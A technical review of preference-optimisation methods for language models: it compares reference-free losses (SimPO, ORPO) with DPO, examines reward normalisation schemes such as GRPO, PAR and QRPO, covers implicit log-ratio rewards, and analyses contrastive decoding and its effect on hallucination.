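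However, nothing in SimPO's loss refers to the starting model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) objects that SimPO keeps strengthening the policy's preference for the chosen response after the policy already prefers it, which can make the model overconfident whether or not the response is true. The paper describes this as lasting until the chosen response's lead reaches γ/β, but the gradient weight is still 0.5 at that point and fades gradually afterward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that developers can't safely train SimPO to convergence and have to stop early. Pan and colleagues also mention a higher risk that the model forgets earlier abilities.

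SimPO needs less memory than the usual implementation of DPO, but the SimPO paper acknowledges that DPO can match it by computing the reference's scores separately.

### Do losses without a reference still win once β is tuned?

ORPO's early advantage over DPO depended partly on a poor choice of β for DPO. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, a well-known DPO model, scored 13.42 with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues' DPO model scored 16.25 with β = 0.01. They took ORPO's score from a public leaderboard, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

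Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025, published at ICML 2026). They gave eight methods the same SFT model and data, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. ORPO has no β, so they added one that multiplies the log of the odds ratio.

The same paper also tests whether ORPO needs its likelihood term. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original one-stage method had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Fine-tuning the model first and then training it with the odds-ratio term alone raised the rate to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the likelihood term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4%. The likelihood term was supposed to make up for the missing reference, but it hurt performance once the model had gone through SFT. The odds-ratio term may be enough by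 itself because it also raises the chosen response's likelihood somewhat.

With β tuned, the presence of a reference made little difference. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 91.2% of comparisons with DPO, 91.6% with SimPO and 90.2% with ORPO. On Arena-Hard, the larger Llama-3.1-8B model scored as follows, with confidence intervals of about 2 points either way:

| Method | Uses a reference | Compares the two responses directly | Arena-Hard win rate |
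|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | No | Yes | 21.5% |
| ORPO (second stage only) | No | Yes | 20.9% |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | 19.1% |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Yes | No | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | No | 15.2% |
| NCA | Yes | No | 15.1% |
| ASFT | No | No | 13.5% |

The methods in the lower half separately raise the score of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, instead of training only on the difference between the two. This distinction predicts a method's ranking much better than whether it uses a reference. The pattern also held on Mistral-7B, where SimPO was best on Arena-Hard and IPO, a variant of DPO that keeps the reference, was best on AlpacaEval. In mathematics tests with Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, neither kind of score was consistently better.

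The reference did seem to matter when the starting model was poorly trained. With only 1% to 5% of the usual SFT data, roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. With 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full performance. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that SimPO and ORPO base their weights on the policy's own rankings, which mean little in a model that has barely learned to answer. However, the experiments reused settings tuned for the fully trained SFT model, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

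Results for SimPO differ in two other tuned comparisons. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Tülu 3 8B with SimPO and with DPO on the same weak preference data. SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4. The gap was much larger on AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO scored 36.1, but SimPO was slightly better on programming. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points when the response pairs came from other models, but lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points when the models being trained had written the responses.

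Pan and colleagues suspect that length is the reason. In the pairs from other models, the two responses differed by an average of 47% of the longer response's length, compared with 22% to 30% in pairs the models wrote themselves. SimPO's length normalisation therefore has more to correct in the pairs from other models. If they are right, SimPO's advantage on those pairs comes from normalising length, not from removing the reference. Wu and Echarghaoui's version of DPO also normalises by length, so a fair test would compare it with SimPO while tuning β and the target margin for both. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO, which moves gradually from SimPO at α = 0 to DPO at α = 1. This would let researchers vary the reference's influence instead of only keeping or removing it.

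## How do reference scores change a normalised reward?

A reference model can supply responses as well as probabilities. A reward model scores those responses, and developers use the scores to normalise raw rewards. For example, a raw score of 6 is easier to interpret if we know that the SFT model's responses to the same prompt average 2.

Suppose a response scores 6 and a slightly better version scores 7. The table compares four normalisations under two references. The weak reference's scores on this prompt follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The strong reference's scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

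| Normalisation | Reward at 6, weak reference | Reward at 6, strong reference | Gain from 6 to 7, weak | Gain from 6 to 7, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| log σ(r − mean) | −0.02 | −2.13 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Percentile rank | 0.977 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.136 |

The same response beats 97.7% of the weak reference's responses and 2.3% of the strong one's. But the optimal policy depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the last two columns matter more. The choice of reference affects them in every row except the first.

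### Subtracting a baseline

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Subtracting the same baseline from every reward for a prompt multiplies all these factors by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. So the optimum is the same whichever model supplied the baseline.

A baseline can still make training more stable. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, so if all the responses score around 100, random variation in which ones the policy samples can outweigh the small differences between them. Wang and colleagues found that subtracting a reference score alone made no difference to their results. They trained with PPO, which normally has a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, so training already had a baseline.

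GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which rises as the policy improves. If the SFT model averages 2 and the policy has improved to an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 1, subtracting the SFT average leaves rewards of around 6. Subtracting the group's average leaves rewards of around plus or minus 1. But the group's rewards then always average zero, so developers can't use them to see whether the policy has improved on the SFT model.

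In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported larger benefits from a fixed baseline. They sampled up to five responses per prompt from an SFT version of Llama 7B and subtracted their average score from each reward. On prompts testing harmlessness, the resulting model beat ordinary PPO in 32% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and humans, lost in 15% and tied in the rest. Its advantage was smaller when a separate reward model scored the responses, with win rates of 54.4% on dialogue and 51.8% on safety data.

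But Shen and colleagues also changed the scale of the reward. They multiplied the centred reward by the running average of the raw reward divided by the running average of the centred reward. If those averages were 6 and 0.5, the factor would be 12, which has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 12. Early in training, when the policy is still close to the SFT model, the centred average is near zero and the factor could be far larger. The gains may come from a weaker penalty rather than from the baseline.

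They also argue that subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their analysis, rewards are 0 or 1, and the expected centred reward is multiplied by 1 − c₀ − c₁, where c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good responses. However, the same factor already shrinks the gap between good and bad responses in the raw reward. If both error rates are 20%, a good response earns a raw reward of 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 with or without subtraction.

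### Dividing by the spread

Dividing rewards by s(x), the standard deviation of the reference's scores on prompt x, replaces exp(r/β) with exp(r/(β·s(x))), so each prompt in effect has its own penalty strength, β·s(x). Suppose β is 0.1 and the better of two responses scores 1 point higher than the other. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e^20, or about 485 million. If it is 4, the policy multiplies them by e^2.5, or about 12.

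Dividing the reward by the spread of the reference's scores on each prompt makes sense if the reward model uses a wider range of scores on some prompts for no good reason. It is harmful if the reference's responses get similar scores because they are equally good, since dividing by a small spread magnifies small errors in the reward.

Dividing the rewards for all prompts by one shared number has the same effect as changing β. In some PPO implementations, that number is a running standard deviation of the rewards. Shen and colleagues saw it increase steadily during training, so the normalised rewards shrank and learning slowed.

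GRPO computes both the baseline and the spread from the current policy's own samples. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) find that, with large groups, the effective penalty strength at the policies where GRPO would settle is β times the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 99% of the time. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy concentrates on one answer.

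When there are only two possible answers, the size of the reward gap cancels out of the normalised reward. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer one time in a million, the better answer's reward is 0.1 higher, and β is 0.04, which was the default in the TRL training library. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the better answer about 0.001% of the time. By Vojnovic and Yun's equations, GRPO settles on a policy that gives it 99.8% of the time, and would do so even if the gap were 0.001.

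Division by the spread is only part of the reason. GRPO's usual penalty has the same gradient as the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), at the point where training settles. This divergence penalises responses that the reference rarely gives much less, so even without the division the policy would still give the better answer 60% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty and dropping the division brings GRPO close to ordinary RLHF. Their analysis leaves out clipping and covers where training settles, not whether the policy ever samples the rare answer.

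### Curved transforms

A curved transform can make further improvement count for less once a response is good enough. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a definition of "good": a response is good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. As in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text, the reward is the log of this probability:

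u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Well below the reference score, the normalised reward u rises by almost one point for each point of raw reward. Above the reference score, u flattens out towards zero. A 4-point gain in raw reward adds about 0.12 to u when it goes from 2 to 6 points above the reference, but about 3.88 when it goes from 6 to 2 points below. If a stronger reference scored 8 points higher, the first gain would therefore add 3.88 instead of 0.12.

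Wang and colleagues give an example with one response that people would prefer to the reference 99% of the time and a second that they would prefer 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while the optimal policy for the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.1.

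The transform was tested by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless, with several strengths of KL penalty. At every distance from the SFT model, the transformed reward led to higher win rates than the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. It also made the trained model less likely to write answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward model overrated.

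The reference score has to suit the prompt. Wang and colleagues got worse results with a reference score of zero for every prompt than with the raw reward. A reference score that is too low makes rewards flatten out while responses are still poor, and one that is too high makes the transform almost linear, so it has no effect.

The transform also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw reward. The transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because their sum is the log of the probability that a response is both helpful and harmless.

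*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses the probability σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward, averaged over several reference responses from the SFT model. PAR is steepest at the reference score and flat at both ends, so unlike log σ, it rises little when a terrible response improves.

They compared it with other normalisations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch. The scores are length-controlled win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

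| Reward | Uses reference scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | No | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | No | 0.0% |
| log σ, 85th percentile of SFT scores as reference | Yes | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | No | 67.0% |
| PAR | Yes | 70.8% |

The second-best method uses no reference scores and only rescales the reward linearly, by its minimum and maximum. At any moment, this has the same effect as changing β. Fu and colleagues used a very weak penalty, β = 0.005. If the rewards covered a range of 20 points, rescaling would be equivalent to raising β to 0.1. In a separate test with the raw reward, they raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 and the win rate improved. A well-tuned β might therefore have closed much of the gap between the raw reward and PAR.

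The weak penalty may also explain why log σ did so much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. At β = 0.005, even a reward gain of 0.12 multiplies a response's odds by about 65 billion, so flattening the reward hardly limits the optimal policy. The same is true of PAR, since the two curves are almost parallel well above the reference score. So PAR's advantage over log σ probably comes from its lower reference score or from its milder treatment of bad responses, which keeps rewards within a narrow range and makes the critic's task easier.

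Other results also support using the curve and the reference. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, PAR kept its high win rate, while that of min–max rescaling declined. PAR did about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, but much worse with none. The reward model's estimated probability that the policy's response was better than the SFT model's matched an outside judge's verdicts only up to about 80%, or a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, a higher score was little evidence of better quality, which is a good reason to flatten the reward there.

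PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% during training, and with PAR it still fell to about 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps by stabilising the critic, which GRPO lacks. GRPO may also undo PAR's flattening when it divides by the spread of rewards in a group. If a group contains two responses that score 2 and 6 points above the reference, PAR gives them rewards of 0.88 and 0.998, but GRPO then turns these into −1 and +1, exactly as it would with the raw scores.

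### Percentile ranks

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) replaces a response's score with the share of reference responses that score no higher. QRPO uses this rank to compute the normalising constant Z(x), which DPO can only cancel by comparing pairs of responses. Estimating Z(x) from raw rewards is impractical. With normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, it would take about 10^40 samples.

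Percentile ranks avoid this problem because the reference's own ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reference is. Averaging exp(rank/β) over that range gives

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

Because Z is known, QRPO can train on single responses. It minimises the squared difference between β log(π_θ/π_ref) and a target, which is the response's rank minus β log Z. At β = 0.1, the target probability is 10 times the reference probability for a top-ranked response, equal to it for a response at the 77th percentile, and about 7% of it for a median response.

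Under this reward, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1/β times as likely as the reference does, however good the response is. At β = 0.1, that limit is a factor of 10, so an excellent response that the reference gives one time in a million could rise only to one in 100,000. With a raw reward 1 point higher than any other response's, it would reach 2% at the same β. The optimal policy under the normalised reward is roughly equivalent to sampling 11 responses from the reference and keeping the best, so it will rarely give a response that 11 samples would almost never include.

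QRPO did well against methods that learn from pairs, each tuned over 225 training runs. Trained on UltraFeedback from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.0% for SimPO and 39.4% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, all three scored 38.8%. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, DPO's 30.2% and SimPO's 22.3%.

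The best chat models used only one or three reference responses per prompt. With one, the estimated rank can only be 0 or 1, so the reward only shows whether the response beat a single sample. More reference responses helped when the reference model had written the training data. They made little difference when a stronger model had written it, because most of the training responses then ranked near the top, and comparing them with more of the reference model's weaker responses couldn't separate them.

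### Log-ratios used as rewards

Instead of using reference scores to adjust a reward, developers can use a log-ratio as the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_φ is a language model trained on preferences or on labels of correct and incorrect answers. This is called an implicit reward model, and DPO produces one as a by-product. The reference is normally the model from which π_φ was trained.

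The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward also splits into a reward for each token or step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used this to score steps in mathematical reasoning with a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Adding labels for individual steps did not improve the results.

A later method, PRIME, uses such rewards during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps training the implicit reward model on outcome labels for the policy's new responses and combines the step rewards with the outcome reward. It subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide by the spread.

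If π_φ stays fixed, swapping the reference changes the rewards directly. Suppose π_φ gives a step a probability of 0.3. The reward for that step is 1.10β if the reference gives it a probability of 0.1, and −0.69β if the reference gives it 0.6.

If π_φ is retrained with the new reference, it can in principle fit the same rewards for complete responses, but the credit for individual steps still changes. For a perfectly trained π_φ, the reward accumulated up to some point equals, apart from a constant,

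β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference would finish the response. A step therefore earns credit for improving the reference's chances of success. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, β is 1, and a step raises a weak reference's chance of success from 10% to 50%. The step earns 0.46. If the same step raises a stronger reference's chance only from 80% to 90%, it earns 0.07.

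*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the policy from before the latest update as the reference. According to the formula, this should shift credit towards the steps the current policy still tends to get wrong, whereas a fixed reference would keep rewarding steps the policy has already learned.

The reference also drops out if a developer uses the log-ratio as the only reward and adds a KL penalty with the same β and the same reference. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving the objective −β KL(π_θ ‖ π_φ), so the optimal policy is π_φ. Reinforcement learning can improve on π_φ only if the objective changes, for example by adding an outcome reward.

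### How well do log-ratio rewards generalise?

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which they call explicit. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The figures are the average share of preference pairs that the reward models ranked correctly.

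| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did worst when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. In a simpler test, Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it, using four wordings of each response. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

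One explanation is that an explicit model scores its internal representation of the response, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings, while an implicit model's reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of another, because probabilities must sum to one. The proof of this effect assumes one-token responses and fixed internal representations, but the experiments had neither restriction.

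The reference doesn't seem to cause the gap, which remained when Razin and colleagues left the reference out of the reward. They also tested a common explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, but it produced no correct routes.

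These tests scored complete responses, so they don't directly measure the step rewards that PRIME uses. PRIME also retrains its reward model on the policy's latest responses, which should reduce the problem of unfamiliar wording. The risk is greater when a developer trains an implicit reward model once and keeps using it as the policy's style changes.

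## What must the weaker model get wrong for contrastive decoding to work?

Contrastive decoding also scores text by a log-ratio, that of the expert to the weaker amateur, but it does so during generation. To choose each token, a program takes these steps:

1. Run both models on the prompt and the text so far. Each gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score that becomes a probability after normalisation.
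2. Discard every token whose probability under the expert is below a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the expert's top probability.
3. Score each remaining token as (1 + λ) times the expert's logit minus λ times the amateur's.
4. Append the token with the highest score, or sample one with the scores as logits, and repeat.

The formula in step 3 comes from *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023). The original method, by Li and colleagues, scored tokens by the log-ratio alone, which corresponds to a very large λ. The two models need the same vocabulary because the subtraction happens token by token. DPO does not have this requirement.

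### The expert's distribution, tilted

Apart from step 2, the scores give each token a probability of

p_CD ∝ p_expert · (p_expert / p_amateur)^λ = p_expert · exp(λ log(p_expert / p_amateur))

This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. The expert is π_ref, the log-ratio is the reward, and λ is 1/β. The output therefore stays close to the expert, while the amateur only helps to define the reward. The match holds for one token at a time, because an optimal policy for whole responses would also account for where each token is likely to lead, which contrastive decoding doesn't do.

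Suppose the expert gives a repeated word a probability of 40% and a new word 30%, while the amateur gives them 60% and 10%. At λ = 0.5, the odds of the repeated word against the new one fall from 1.33 to 0.63, so the new word becomes more likely.

### Why implausible tokens have to go first

A log-ratio can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the expert assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10^−9 and the amateur assigned it 8 × 10^−14. The token was unrelated to the text, but it had the highest log-ratio of any token, about 10.6.

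The opposite problem arises when the next token is obvious. The models split "unicorn" into two tokens, and after "unic" both gave the ending a probability of about 0.99, so the log-ratio was only 0.0006, lower than for bad continuations. The plausibility rule solves both problems. It removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only one candidate, so the amateur can't affect the choice.

When Li and colleagues dropped the rule, their score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The rule matters less at small λ, because the expert's own probability then counts for more. At λ = 0.5, "NetMessage" would have a weight of about 6 × 10^−7 before normalisation, too little to matter. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the exact threshold made little difference as long as λ was below 1.

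### What the amateur should share and what it should lack

The method assumes that the amateur has the expert's faults more strongly and lacks its strengths. "More strongly" means that the amateur favours faulty text over good text by a wider margin. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the expert's average log-probability was −0.79 per token for repetitive text and −3.20 for human text, which is why searching for the most probable text produces repetition. The log-ratio was 0.21 per token for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text, so the amateur's log-probabilities must have been −1.00 and −3.82. The amateur was less likely than the expert to produce either text, but it favoured the repetitive one by 2.82 nats per token, compared with the expert's 2.41. Subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's therefore gives the human text the higher score, by 0.41 nats per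 token.

Li and colleagues tried different amateurs within the GPT-2 family. The largest expert with the smallest amateur worked best, and an amateur larger than the expert made the text worse. Using one model in both roles gave highly repetitive text, since there was no difference to exploit. (With the (1 + λ) formula, an identical amateur just returns the expert's own distribution.)

A very weak amateur didn't work well either. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73. The smallest GPT-2 gave 0.92 to 0.94, and nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most likely tokens without an amateur, gave 0.87 to 0.91. Li and colleagues think the trigram model's mistakes are too unlike the expert's. In summarisation, by contrast, a small model fine-tuned for the task already favoured good summaries, so subtracting its scores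 gave worse results than using the expert alone.

### Amateurs for mathematical reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis applied the method to GSM8K school mathematics with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a 2023 base model, as the expert.

| Amateur | λ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0% |
| 1.5B | 0.25 | 57.7% |
| 1.5B | 0.5 | 56.8% |
| 1.5B | 1 | 44.6% |
| 7B, fully trained | 0.5 | 49.9% |
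| 7B, 23% of the way through training | 0.5 | 56.8% |
| 7B, 10% of the way through training | 0.5 | 57.0% |
| The expert, prompted with incorrect solutions | 0.5 | 52.0% |

The three 7B amateurs were checkpoints of the same model, so size can't explain why the fully trained one did worse. A more likely reason is that it had learned some of the reasoning the expert needed, so subtracting its scores penalised correct steps. The badly prompted expert was also a poor source of mistakes, because it still solved 41% of the problems by itself.

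The method didn't consistently help when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and it slightly lowered accuracy on MATH, a much harder benchmark. Factual recall also fell, from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, possibly because small models get many common facts right too, so the subtraction lowers the scores of correct answers as well as wrong ones.

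Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had less success with the same family of experts in *DoLa*. A 7B amateur lowered the 65B model's GSM8K score from 51.2% to 44.0%. In an appendix, they tried other public models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters as amateurs. The smallest did better than the original 7B amateur, but most results only matched the expert alone, and they found no significant improvement.

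Two differences in method may explain the disagreement. O'Brien and Lewis used a 1.5B amateur trained on the same data as the expert. Its weights aren't public, so Chuang and colleagues had to use substitutes. Chuang and colleagues also followed Li and colleagues' original method, which scores tokens by the log-ratio alone. O'Brien and Lewis's gain had turned into a loss by λ = 1, so even a good amateur might well have failed in Chuang and colleagues' test.

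Because the log-ratio measures how the two models differ, contrastive decoding can exaggerate something that the expert already does too often if the amateur lacks it. Chuang and colleagues found an example on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible answer. The 33B LLaMA gave this answer to 38% of the questions by itself and to 63% with a 7B amateur. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following the instructions in the prompt and that the subtraction exaggerated this advantage. The share of truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the share of informative ones fell from 69% to 45%.

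DoLa uses the expert's early layers as the amateur. At each token, it computes next-token probabilities from several early layers and picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It then subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. DoLa raised the 65B model's GSM8K score to 54.0% and reduced "I have no comment" answers. But it made GPT-2 Medium worse at factual questions, perhaps because such a small model has little factual knowledge in any layer.

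### When does subtraction reduce errors?

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, give a mathematical account of what the amateur needs. They imagine an ideal model, trained on as much data as anyone could want, and define a model's error as its logit for a token minus the ideal model's. The expert's errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε. The amateur's errors also average zero, but they are k times as large. After the subtraction, the error is

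(1 + λ) · expert's error − λ · amateur's error

If the two errors are perfectly correlated, the amateur's error is always k times the expert's, and the standard deviation falls from ε to (1 − λ(k − 1))ε, as long as λ isn't too large. If they are independent, the subtraction only adds noise, and the variance rises to ((1 + λ)² + λ²k²)ε².

Tao and colleagues consider only these two extremes. For a correlation of ρ between them, the standard formula for the variance of a difference gives

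variance / ε² = (1 + λ)² + λ²k² − 2λ(1 + λ)kρ

Suppose the amateur's errors are twice as large as the expert's (k = 2) and λ is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 3.25 − 3ρ, so contrastive decoding reduces the error variance only if ρ is above 0.75. At a correlation of 0.5, it increases the variance by 75%. The table gives the variance relative to the expert's for k = 2 and three values of λ.

| Correlation of the errors | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
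|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 3.25 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |

A small λ is safer when the correlation is uncertain. As λ approaches zero, the required correlation approaches 1/k, so an amateur with larger errors can be useful at a lower correlation. An amateur whose errors are no larger than the expert's cannot reduce the variance even at a correlation of 1. This may be why the fully trained 7B LLaMA was a worse amateur than its earlier checkpoints, although nobody has measured these correlations.

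The analysis concerns distance from ideal logits, but a model can move closer to the ideal on average and still choose the wrong token. It also assumes that errors average to zero, whereas a tendency to repeat is an error in one direction. Subtraction can still reduce such a bias. If the expert overrates repetition by 1 nat and the amateur by 2, the result at λ = 0.5 overrates it by 0.5 nats.

Tao and colleagues tested their account on four small models that they fine-tuned on limited data for law, mathematics and logic problems in Chinese. They saved checkpoints after one and two passes through the data. They made the expert by extrapolation, moving the second checkpoint's weights a little further in the direction they had changed since the first. They then tried the original model and each checkpoint as the amateur.

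The second checkpoint, the nearest to the expert, was the best amateur for every model and task. Using the first checkpoint as the amateur often did not improve the extrapolated model's accuracy. Using the original model often gave worse results than the second checkpoint alone, without contrast. (The next section covers subtracting an untuned model from its tuned version.) The better results with a nearby amateur seem to contradict O'Brien and Lewis's preference for a much weaker one, but the formula allows for both findings. A distant amateur's larger errors help, but they may be less correlated with the expert's errors, which reduces the benefit.

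The full method improved on ordinary fine-tuning in 117 of 120 runs, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Much of this gain came from extrapolation. Contrastive decoding added 0.3 to 0.7 points for three of the models and 2.8 for the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B.

The success of the nearest checkpoint also has a simpler explanation. When two sets of weights are very close, the difference in logits is almost proportional to the difference in weights. Adding λ times the difference in logits is then nearly the same as scaling the difference in weights by 1 + λ. The contrast may therefore have continued a change that was already helping, without cancelling any shared errors.

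### Several amateurs at once

A single small model may not have all of the expert's faults. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) therefore combines up to three small models, or amateurs. One version subtracts the average of the amateurs' log-probabilities, which amounts to using the geometric mean of their probabilities as a single amateur. Another penalises a token according to how many of the amateurs rank it highly.

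The gains over one amateur were small. On news articles, a score for how well the text stayed on topic rose from 0.52 to 0.57, and MAUVE rose from 0.91 to 0.92. Human judges preferred the new method's text for coherence in 58% of comparisons, but not for fluency. Generation took 3.7 to 3.9 times as long as with the expert alone, compared with 2.1 times for one amateur. Sen and colleagues report that the benefit levels off at three amateurs, but give no scores for more than three.

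Choosing an amateur with a known fault was more useful. When Sen and colleagues replaced one of the three amateurs with a model trained on informal text, a formality score for encyclopedia-style writing rose from 0.74 to 0.81, and the other measures barely changed. All of these results come from GPT-2 and OPT, which are old models. Sen and colleagues' scores for ordinary contrastive decoding are also far below those that Li and colleagues reported for supposedly the same set-up, so the comparison needs repeating.

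### Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucination?

Models that process images often describe objects that aren't there. Many proposed remedies use contrastive decoding with the same model as both expert and amateur, and weaken the amateur by corrupting its input. One method adds noise to the image, another adds a misleading instruction, and a third keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The corrupted input is supposed to make the model guess from what usually appears in similar images, so that the subtraction removes those guesses.

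*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) re-examined these methods. Such work often uses ordinary sampling as the baseline, which sometimes picks unlikely tokens. The plausibility rule removes unlikely tokens with or without an amateur, so Bendre and colleagues tested the rule alone. They also tested greedy decoding, which always takes the expert's top token. The figures are the percentages of 500 captions that mentioned an absent object.

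| Decoding method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative image parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding worked best for all three models. On Qwen and InternVL, adding either contrast to the plausibility rule made the captions worse. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average size and spread, the error rate on LLaVA fell from 57.2% to 51.4% in the noisy-image method and barely changed in the other.

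A further test of why the contrast failed used 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. When LLaVA wrongly answered "yes", contrast with a noisy image raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.32 on average. This can only happen if the amateur leaned less towards "yes" than the expert did. The noise was supposed to strengthen the lean towards "yes" but weakened it, so the subtraction made LLaVA more confident in 96.5% of these wrong answers.

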